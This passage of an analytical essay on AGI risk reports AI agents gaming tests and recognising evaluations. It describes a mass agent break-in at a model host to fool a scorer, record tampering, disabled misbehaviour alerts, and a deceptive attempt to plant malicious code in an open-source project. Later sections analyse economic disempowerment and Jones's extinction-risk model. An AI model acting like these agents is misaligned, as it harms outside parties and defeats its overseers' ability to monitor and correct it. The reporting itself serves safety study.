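However, the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did. Suppose a model acts covertly 13% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 97% of the tests, it would score 0.4% without being any more honest in ordinary use. This is an extreme case, and the training probably did make o3 more honest. But the score alone doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

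The problem affects more than one model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites several earlier studies of it, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. More realistic tests should help, but more capable models will also be better at noticing any remaining differences from real use. A test can show that a system behaves well only if the system can't tell the test from real use, and testers may not know whether it can.

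AI might also help to fix such faults. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that acted as alignment researchers. Each agent proposed training methods and data, tested them on a model, looked at the results and tried again. The agents targeted ten known failures, including deceiving users, flattering them and complying with attempts to get round a model's rules. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted the work, reports that its model Claude found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable.

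For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model started at 60%, for example, the agents would bring it to 94% and the researchers to 68%. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen during the research, in simulated conversations with a hostile user, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

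This is encouraging because it suggests that faults can be corrected about as fast as people can measure them. However, Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks already measured them. An agent that tries one method after another needs a score to identify which worked, and nobody can reliably score whether a system is hiding a long-term plan. The approach also depends on the AI researchers themselves being trustworthy.

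Most of these experiments test one model at a time. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents. A company that replaced a department with AI would presumably use such a team.

### Developers as judges of their own models

Before releasing a model, developers publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assesses alignment risk partly by comparing the model with Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the resulting verdict, "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". In September Anthropic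 also gave Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, a low misalignment rating.

Rating a new model by comparing it with an old one saves effort, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier rating. The company that sells the model also decides the rating. Anthropic knows far more than any outsider about how it trained Claude, so its rating is useful, but it would lose a good deal of money if that rating were "high".

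Findings about an AI system's behaviour can depend heavily on the test, as OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, and better at staying within its authorised scope. The newsletter Transformer gives a much more worrying account, based on OpenAI's own system card. It reports that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and is remarkably aware of when someone is testing it.

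The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also examined Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in a full simulation Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside the task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. These figures count completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness, so they may not contradict OpenAI's claim, although they seem to. If Sol tried as often but failed more, Astra would be more dangerous without being worse aligned.

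Decisions that cost a developer money are more convincing than favourable ratings. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to overlook this, so the tests probably found a real problem. The decision also shows that at least one company's testing can stop a release, though outsiders can't tell how many similar problems these tests would miss.

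### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, to spend six days on its premises studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

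The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of secret data as proof. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible by the permitted route. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for others in a shared company system. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

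Most of the agents were trying to find out how the test would be scored. They had worked out the secret data within hours, but they expected an automatic judge to read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They were looking for data at Hugging Face that might show how the judge worked, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and one agent could be assigned several motives.

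| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI was not using such a judge. The agents could have passed by submitting the answer they already had, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

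The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and some questioned whether those actions were ethical. One refused to take part, and another decided not to shut down Hugging Face's machines, though it could have. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did so.

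Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in doing this, and about 7% managed small trial runs. They were nearly always trying to fool the automatic judge. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, although many worked hard to get round automated security checks.

The investigation had considerable limits. OpenAI chose the dates. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, six of which closely matched questions METR had already published, and OpenAI requested the seventh. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. There was far too much material for three people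 to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of Sol, and the rest were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The broad facts do not depend much on those judgments, because the messages exist and Hugging Face recorded the break-in. The classification of motives is weaker evidence because it relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully describe what caused their behaviour, and on another AI system's summary of that reasoning.

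### The British test

A smaller case later in July involved another company's model. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but they had open internet access to download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

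In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute considered this its clearest example so far of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without a specific instruction to deceive.

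If nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, then 21% of its 43 runs went wrong, compared with one of Sol's 35. This percentage would be a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. The 44 runs with the other five models included no such actions, though less capable models may just not have come up with them.

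AISI gives several reasons for this behaviour: the agents were persistent, nobody had told them to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to believe that the task had no permitted solution. It adds that this is not a full explanation, because an agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had all the information it needed. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. An agent that thinks it is deceiving a fictional programmer is less worrying than one that knows he is real, but the real programmer receives the same messages in both cases.

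### Disclosures since September

OpenAI has since begun to publish such cases regularly. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* was published on 16 September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. One involved an agent removing the "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A model trained on a century of science fiction could produce that phrase, alarming as it sounds, without any lasting wish for independence.

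In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical and did not discover or disclose them until months later. The delay is arguably more important than the incidents, because arguments that people can keep control of AI assume that people will notice failures soon enough to respond.

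A few days later OpenAI reported that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened an internal system that flags AI misbehaviour, and had turned off some of its alerts. Ghaffary (2026) writes in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company is examining whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring, and does not yet have a "satisfying explanation". An agent might switch off a noisy alert just to finish a job, as a programmer might. It would be much more serious if agents did so because the alerts were about them.

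More disclosures do not necessarily mean more misbehaviour. OpenAI had only just started reporting cases under a common framework, and companies that publish nothing appear to have no incidents.

### Zeal, faulty tests or aims of their own

The incidents could have happened because the agents pursued their assigned tasks too zealously, because the tests were badly set up, or because the agents had aims of their own. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same agent.

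Bad set-up clearly contributed to the agents' behaviour. If every ExploitGym task had been solvable, far fewer agents would have looked for ways to cheat, and better isolation would have kept them from organising. AISI had switched off safety filters and allowed internet access, which does not reflect how the public uses these models. But faulty conditions do more to explain why an agent had the opportunity to misbehave than why it took it. An accountant facing an impossible deadline can miss it, complain about it or invent the figures. Ordinary workplaces also have many impossible requests and badly configured software, so an agent has to be safe there too.

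Excessive zeal fits most of the evidence, though the term is slightly generous. AISI concluded that the agents acted to complete the exercise, and nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face sample were looking for something that would help them pass. But the ExploitGym instructions said that only the specified weakness counted, and the agents discussed this rule at length. A zealous but obedient agent would have reported that the task was impossible, which was useful information for OpenAI. These agents tried to get a passing mark whether or not they had done the work it was supposed to measure.

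In a more harmless case of the same thing, an agent learned to collect keys when it should have opened chests. A model rewarded for high marks in training may come to pursue high marks, which would be an aim of its own in a modest sense. Nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedies address the cause, which METR admits could take weeks or months.

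There is little evidence that the agents had larger aims, such as power for its own sake. If they had wanted power, they should have valued their access to Hugging Face whether or not it helped with the test. Instead, one of the main organisers seems to have lost interest when the attack revealed no way to complete its own task. The desire to help other agents looks more like an independent aim, but an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the models had been trained to collaborate in some cases.

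The case gives more support to the theory of instrumental goals. Agents with an ordinary objective collected passwords, extra computers and internet access without being told to, because these seemed likely to be useful for something. Two-thirds of the sampled agents showed this general interest. Self-preservation was much less evident. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. They seem to have cared about the success of the group, which was mostly copies of the same model.

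The best explanation of the two July incidents is therefore that the agents pursued success in a test far beyond what its designers wanted, under conditions that encouraged this more than usual. This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, but it falls well short of the long-term, deliberately hidden goals that the most pessimistic arguments depend on. However, the investigations were not designed to find such goals.

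### Why AGI might behave differently

A good test record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a system completes 1,000 independent tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a system doing a million tasks a day would have 3,000 serious failures a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they don't if the system can tell the two apart. Current systems also have few opportunities to gain much by misbehaving, and AGI may have more.

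Averages can also hide how strongly failures depend on circumstances. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of them. But over 90% of the 533 agents already active there before the attack began quickly joined in. Someone who tested these agents one at a time on tasks they could solve might have seen no problem. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake together, whereas 700 human employees would probably have included several who called the police.

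The failures can't be used to predict how AGI will behave either. Researchers looked for them under unusual conditions, with filters off and on tasks designed to reward hacking. Developers can now train against them, and work by Chen and colleagues suggests that such training can be quite effective once someone has measured the problem. AGI may also come from different methods. The Hugging Face attack involved two models and one company's test environment in July 2026, and the company has since changed both the models and the environment.

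Greater ability could make agents' behaviour better or worse. A more capable agent might understand better what people want and notice sooner that it should stop and ask. But the July agents also failed through poor judgment. They attacked another company to fool a judge that did not exist, and the agent in the British test did not fool the maintainer. A more capable agent with the same motives might have realised that nobody was checking and handed in the answer. There would have been no break-in or investigation, and the test would have recorded an excellent score. Fewer incidents could therefore mean that agents had become more honest, or only that they had become harder to catch.

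## Whether people would do well if the systems obeyed

An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants could still leave other people with very little. Most people now live on their own wages, a family member's wages, or a pension funded by other people's wages. If alignment succeeds and AGI takes over nearly all paid work, they would need another source of income. They could own part of the machinery, receive money from a government that taxes the machinery's owners, or depend on the owners' generosity.

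### Who owns the machines

In a hypothetical country with a total income of 100, workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. AGI then triples total income to 300, but the workers' share falls from 60% to 5% because machines can do nearly everything that workers did. Workers' total pay falls from 60 to 15, while income from capital rises from 40 to 285.

The table shows what happens to the combined income of the 90 people outside the richest ten if everyone earns the same wage, depending on how much of the capital the 90 own.

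| Share of capital owned by the 90 | Their income before | Their income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54 | 13.5 | −75% |
| 10% | 58 | 42 | −28% |
| 30% | 66 | 99 | +50% |
| 90% | 90 | 270 | +200% |

The 90 break even if they own about 17% of the capital. Americans outside the richest tenth own roughly a third of the country's wealth, according to Federal Reserve figures, so as a group they would probably do better than break even. But the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5%. In the example, a half of the population with that little capital would lose 53% of its income. Middle-class wealth is also largely houses and pensions, and it is unclear whether these would rise in value along with data centres.

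There would be plenty of money to prevent this. In the example, a 16% tax on income from capital would replace all the lost wages, and a 37% tax would give workers twice what they used to earn. It is harder to say whether any government would levy such a tax.

Average wages might give little warning of job losses. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks and assume that a person keeps the job as long as one of its core tasks still needs a human. In their benchmark case, further automation reduces total pay and the number of jobs in the same proportion, so average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. For example, a quarter of the workers might earn as much as before while the rest earn nothing.

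People in poor countries could do worse still. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI may undo development strategies based on cheap labour. A garment worker in Bangladesh could lose her job to a machine whose owner pays tax in California, and Californians would decide how to spend the revenue. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on AGI and political power, Drago and Laine doubt that states would extend a basic income to foreigners. They also expect people in poor countries to have fewer chances to emigrate, because rich countries would no longer need immigrants' work.

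### Why being needed has protected people

Governments and employers have had to treat people tolerably well partly because they needed their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people influence society not only by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also by doing the work that no economy, army or tax office could function without. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to fund schools, and a ruler who depends on soldiers can't treat their families too badly. If machines did all this work, people might keep the vote but lose much of what had made governments listen to them.

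This could happen even if every AI system were perfectly obedient. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one whose AI decides faster and better, and a country that insists on human generals may fear losing a war. Each decision to hand over more work can be sensible on its own. Companies that profit from automation can then spend more on lobbying against laws that protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar danger in culture. Ideologies that ruin their believers have usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without healthy human believers.

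People might remain comfortable, or even get richer, while losing influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe an absolute version, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. For example, a pensioner who spends most of her income on rent and heating would be worse off if her income doubled but those costs tripled.

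Voters could presumably see some of this coming and demand a share of the output. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem to the state, because citizens who live on government payments give the government power over them. This is a real danger, but those citizens wouldn't necessarily be helpless. Pensioners in many democracies already live largely on state payments, and politicians are afraid of them because they vote. Admittedly, most pensioners have working children and can say that they paid in.

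*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a suitably strict standard for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it, so dependence alone is not enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by causing strikes, new laws or a financial crisis.

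Automation might also run short of money. Workers' savings pay for some investment, so firms that replaced workers too quickly could cut off part of their own funding. Edhan and Hellman calculate when this limit disappears, a point they call breakaway. At that point, people who own capital and AI save enough to pay for further automation without workers' savings. Automation can bring breakaway closer even if it slightly reduces output, provided it shifts enough income to owners. The result is theoretical and gives no date, but it suggests that a lack of funds may hold back automation only temporarily.

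Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is a more pessimistic version of the argument. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, or can threaten those in power. If AGI supplied the money, educating a child would bring the state no financial return. People often reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that the demand may survive but nobody will have a reason to fund the school. Their answer goes too far, since parents with dividends could pay for a teacher, and voters already make governments pay for things that bring in no revenue, such as care for the dying. Their argument is stronger for countries where people have neither dividends nor votes.

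### What oil-rich states suggest

The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have worse governments or poorer citizens than one would expect. A ruler who can sell oil doesn't need to tax people, and so has less reason to make them productive or bargain with them.

Even autocracies differ widely in how well their people do. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received a little over $8,000 a head in yearly resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies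 to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine don't expect such threats to work against a ruler with AGI, who could detect nearly every plot and might have autonomous drones to put down an uprising.

Research covering many countries supports a narrower claim than the word "curse" suggests. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) finds strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. No country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. But the evidence on existing democracies is mixed, and some studies find that oil makes them more stable. Other minerals aren't as consistently linked to autocracy, and oil's link appeared only after the 1970s.

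Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt even the general claim about autocracies. They argue that the political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped some new democracies elsewhere to consolidate. Indonesia and Mexico, both major oil producers with long-standing dictatorships, became democracies around the end of the last century.

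Norway is the usual example of a country that managed oil wealth well. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, so Equatorial Guinea would struggle to copy it, but it is a more relevant precedent for other established democracies. The record of oil wealth gives only modest grounds for expecting those democracies' governments to turn on their citizens if AGI brought sudden wealth.

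But AGI would differ from oil in ways that could make the curse stronger. Even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police, army and ministries, so these studies include no example of a government that needs nobody. An oil state also has to plan for the day the oil runs out. The curse could be weaker in one respect, because many competing companies might supply AI, and they would be harder for a ruler to seize than a few oil wells. If competition drove the price of AI services close to cost, much of the gain would go to the people who bought them, but people with no money to spend would not benefit.

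Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. A democracy that came to depend that heavily on a few AI companies would at least have a strong reason to keep them happy.

### Obedience and the concentration of power

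Obedience is dangerous if the person giving orders wants to seize power. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers to fire on crowds and clerks to draw up lists of opponents, and some of them may refuse. An AI system that always does what its operator intends would carry out these orders. Laws could restrict who may use such systems and for what, but if a president chose to break the law, the systems would help her.

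This danger would also last longer than the danger of misalignment. The risk of disobedience would mostly end once developers had learned to build systems that reliably obeyed, but every new president or chief executive might abuse those systems. If the chance of catastrophic abuse were 1% a year, it would be 63% over a century. At 0.1% a year, it would still be nearly 10% over a century.

Several rival operators might keep one another in check, but they might also go to war, and AI attacks could be much easier to deny than a nuclear strike. Developers could instead build AGI that serves a whole society under fixed rules and refuses to help anyone take over that society, but this would mean deliberately making it less obedient. Such a system could also refuse people trying to correct a mistake in its rules, and somebody would have to write those rules. It still seems worth making systems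 refuse a few extreme requests, such as helping with a coup, because wrongly refusing them would do little harm.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rule largely by fear, and nobody can frighten an AI agent into compliance. They would also have more unemployed and angry citizens. The point about fear no longer applies if alignment succeeds, because an obedient system would comply without threats. The angry citizens would remain, though cheap surveillance would make it harder for them to organise.

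Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Drago and Laine observe that talent is hard to buy today. Gifted people are rare and hard to recognise, and many of them care more about their own projects than about a salary. This gives clever people without money a chance to compete with rich people who lack ideas. If investors could copy a brilliant AI engineer as often as they liked, they could start hundreds of companies without having to find human founders. People who owned a lot when AGI arrived, and their children, might then stay ahead for good. Some fortunes would still be lost through bad luck or bad judgment, but earning a new one would be much harder.

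### Whether people need to work

Even with a good income and a secure vote, people might miss being useful. The best-known evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village where the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the effects of a textile factory's closure in the early 1930s. Almost every family lost its livelihood. The villagers had far more free time and the library had stopped charging, but they borrowed only about half as many books as before. Many of the men did little all day and could hardly account for their time.

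Marienthal was also desperately poor, so the study cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money. Later surveys do this better, and generally find that unemployment lowers people's satisfaction with life by more than the lost income would explain. But the unemployed people in these surveys live in societies where most others have jobs. They may feel ashamed, or worry that they will never work again, and both feelings would make less sense if nobody had a job.

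In a 2014 study of German survey data, the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed people became noticeably more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although they had no more work than before. The satisfaction of people who retired from a job changed little on average. Much of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what others expect. Of the groups that researchers have studied, retired people are probably the closest to a population living after AGI, because their friends don't work either and their income doesn't depend on finding a job. However, they have careers to look back on, unlike a twenty-year-old who has never been needed for anything.

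In a study of Swedish lotteries published in 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with life over a decade later. Another study of Swedish winners found that they reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 would earn about $1,000 less a year. Most winners evidently did not rush to give up work. This is good evidence that unearned money doesn't ruin people, but it is weak evidence about how they would fare without the option of a useful job, because the winners kept that option.

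People also find purpose in activities that machines do better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still play chess, watch it and admire the champions. Raising children and looking after friends give many people more satisfaction than their jobs do. The loss of paid work therefore looks less dangerous than the loss of income or political power, at least if people have time to adjust. But no study covers a whole society that has stopped working. Finding new sources of respect might be much harder for millions of people at once than for one person who retires in a society where retirement is already normal.

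### What governments could do

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as its organisers. The statement has only four sentences, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). It warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It mentions large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards, and calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the subject and build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would make AI complement people.

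The statement names no policy, which probably made it easier to sign. The signatories include some of the people building the technology. Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action* lists OpenAI's chief financial officer Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Lichtenberg (2026) adds the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a broad group shows that many serious economists now consider a very large disruption possible, but not that they agree on what to do about it. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, said he wanted to redirect AI to benefit workers, while Korinek stressed having policies ready before the transformation arrives.

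*Cash transfers* are the simplest remedy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists a universal basic income among the common proposals, along with moving taxes from labour to capital. In the example of the 100 people, a basic income equal to half the old average income would cost 50, which is half of output before AGI but only a sixth once AGI has tripled it. But Drago and Laine think that growth fast enough to pay for a widespread basic income will come only with general-purpose robots, which may arrive after office workers have lost their jobs. Governments could borrow to cover the gap, but many already have large debts. Recipients would also have to trust every later government to keep paying.

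*Broad ownership of capital* would give people income as owners. If every American had a stake as large as each Norwegian's share of Norway's oil fund, a 4% return would pay each of them about $12,000 a year. They could also vote their shares, a power that benefit claimants lack. But someone has to buy the assets, preferably before investors realise how valuable they will be, and people without savings can't. Some people will also sell their shares too early if they are allowed to. A public fund could hold the shares for them, but then they would depend on politicians again. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, so such a scheme can last for decades, but since 2016 the state's politicians have repeatedly paid less than the traditional formula would give.

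Drago and Laine doubt that anyone will redistribute wealth on this scale after AGI. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that only total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics have ever reduced it greatly. This may be too bleak a guide, because taxes and benefits in rich democracies already make incomes much more equal every year. Even so, it is a good reason to spread ownership before AGI arrives, while most voters can still withhold their labour.

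*Taxes on capital or compute* could pay for either remedy and correct the present tax system's bias toward automation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, while AI has few equivalent costs. Suppose a worker is paid $50,000 and the employer owes $10,000 in payroll tax, while an AI system does the same job for $55,000. The firm saves $5,000 by automating, even though the AI costs more than the worker's wage. An equal tax on AI would remove that saving, but it would not save jobs that machines can do far more cheaply. If the AI cost $10,000, the government would need a 500% tax to make it as expensive as the worker.

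Compute is easier to tax than software because data centres are large and hard to hide, but companies can rent them abroad, and the tax would be the same whether the compute was used for cancer research or to replace workers. *Position* (2026) argues for a "token tax", tokens being the small pieces of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a government that depends on taxes from AI is in the same position as one that depends on oil, so how it shares the revenue may matter more than how it collects it.

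*Steering AI towards augmentation* is the only one of these remedies meant to keep people necessary. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that help people do more, and eventually AI that works directly for each individual. They argue that technology can spread power as well as concentrate it. Bronze was scarce, so a small warrior elite could use it to dominate. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, so power spread. But armies adopted iron because it helped them win, not to make society more equal. AI developers will likewise find it hard to sell a tool that needs an operator if a competitor's doesn't.

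Governments could still make augmentation more profitable through research grants, taxes and purchasing for schools and hospitals. This might work well for systems that can do only part of a job. But AGI can by definition do the whole job, so keeping a person in it would mean limiting what the machine may do or paying for human labour that nobody needed. These measures are therefore more likely to delay the loss of people's bargaining power than to prevent it, and people could use the delay to acquire a share of the capital.

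## Weighing the economic gain against the risk of catastrophe

People trade money against the risk of death, for instance when they take a dangerous job because it pays more. Economists use such choices to put a price on small risks, and some have used the same method to ask how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for the wealth that AGI might bring. The best-known attempt is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that became a journal article in 2024.

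### A model of growth and extinction

In Jones's simplest model, people choose how many years, *T*, to run an advanced AI system. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by *g* = 10% and carries a chance *δ* that everybody dies. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−*δT*). If *u*(*c*) is the utility, or satisfaction, of a year lived at consumption *c*, and death counts as zero, the aim is to make

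e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*)

as large as possible. Running the system slightly longer adds utility in proportion to *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The extra risk takes away *δ* × *u*(*c*). It is worth continuing as long as the gain is larger, which means as long as

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) < *g* / *δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so the left side is roughly 6. The right side is 10 if *δ* is 1%, which means people should start, but 5 if *δ* is 2%, which means they should never start. Jones calls both risks "completely made up", and nobody can currently tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%.

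How long to continue depends on the utility function, for which Jones uses a standard form:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*), or *ū* + log *c* when *γ* = 1.

The constant *ū* gives life a higher utility than death. *γ* measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, as in the formula for interest rates. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if *γ* is 1 and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2.

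In this example, consumption *c* is 1 today and the yearly risk is 1%. With *γ* = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + log *c*, which reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55 times today's. With *γ* = 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's.

| *γ* | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
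| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The answers differ so much because utility has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. With *γ* = 2, a year at today's average consumption has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Someone with unlimited wealth would be only a sixth better off than an average American now, so it would make little sense to risk much to become richer. With *γ* = 1 there is no ceiling, and a large enough increase in consumption can justify almost any risk.

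Economists infer *γ* from how people save, insure themselves and invest. These choices involve ordinary changes in income, so they reveal very little about how much people would enjoy being 55 times richer. Jones finds the results for *γ* = 1 unappealing and notes that much of the literature uses higher values. Using higher values seems reasonable, but the choice is partly a judgment about which conclusions are acceptable.

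### Longer lives

AI that made people rich might also cure diseases. In a fuller version of the model, Jones assumes a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the technology, and calculates the highest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or halves.

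| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. A second television is worth less than the first, but an extra year of healthy life doesn't lose value in the same way. Jones discounts future years by 1% a year, so with a 1% death rate a person can expect the equivalent of 50 years. With a 0.5% death rate, this rises to about 67. If consumption never changed, the longer life alone would justify a risk of up to 25%, because 75% of 67 is about 50.

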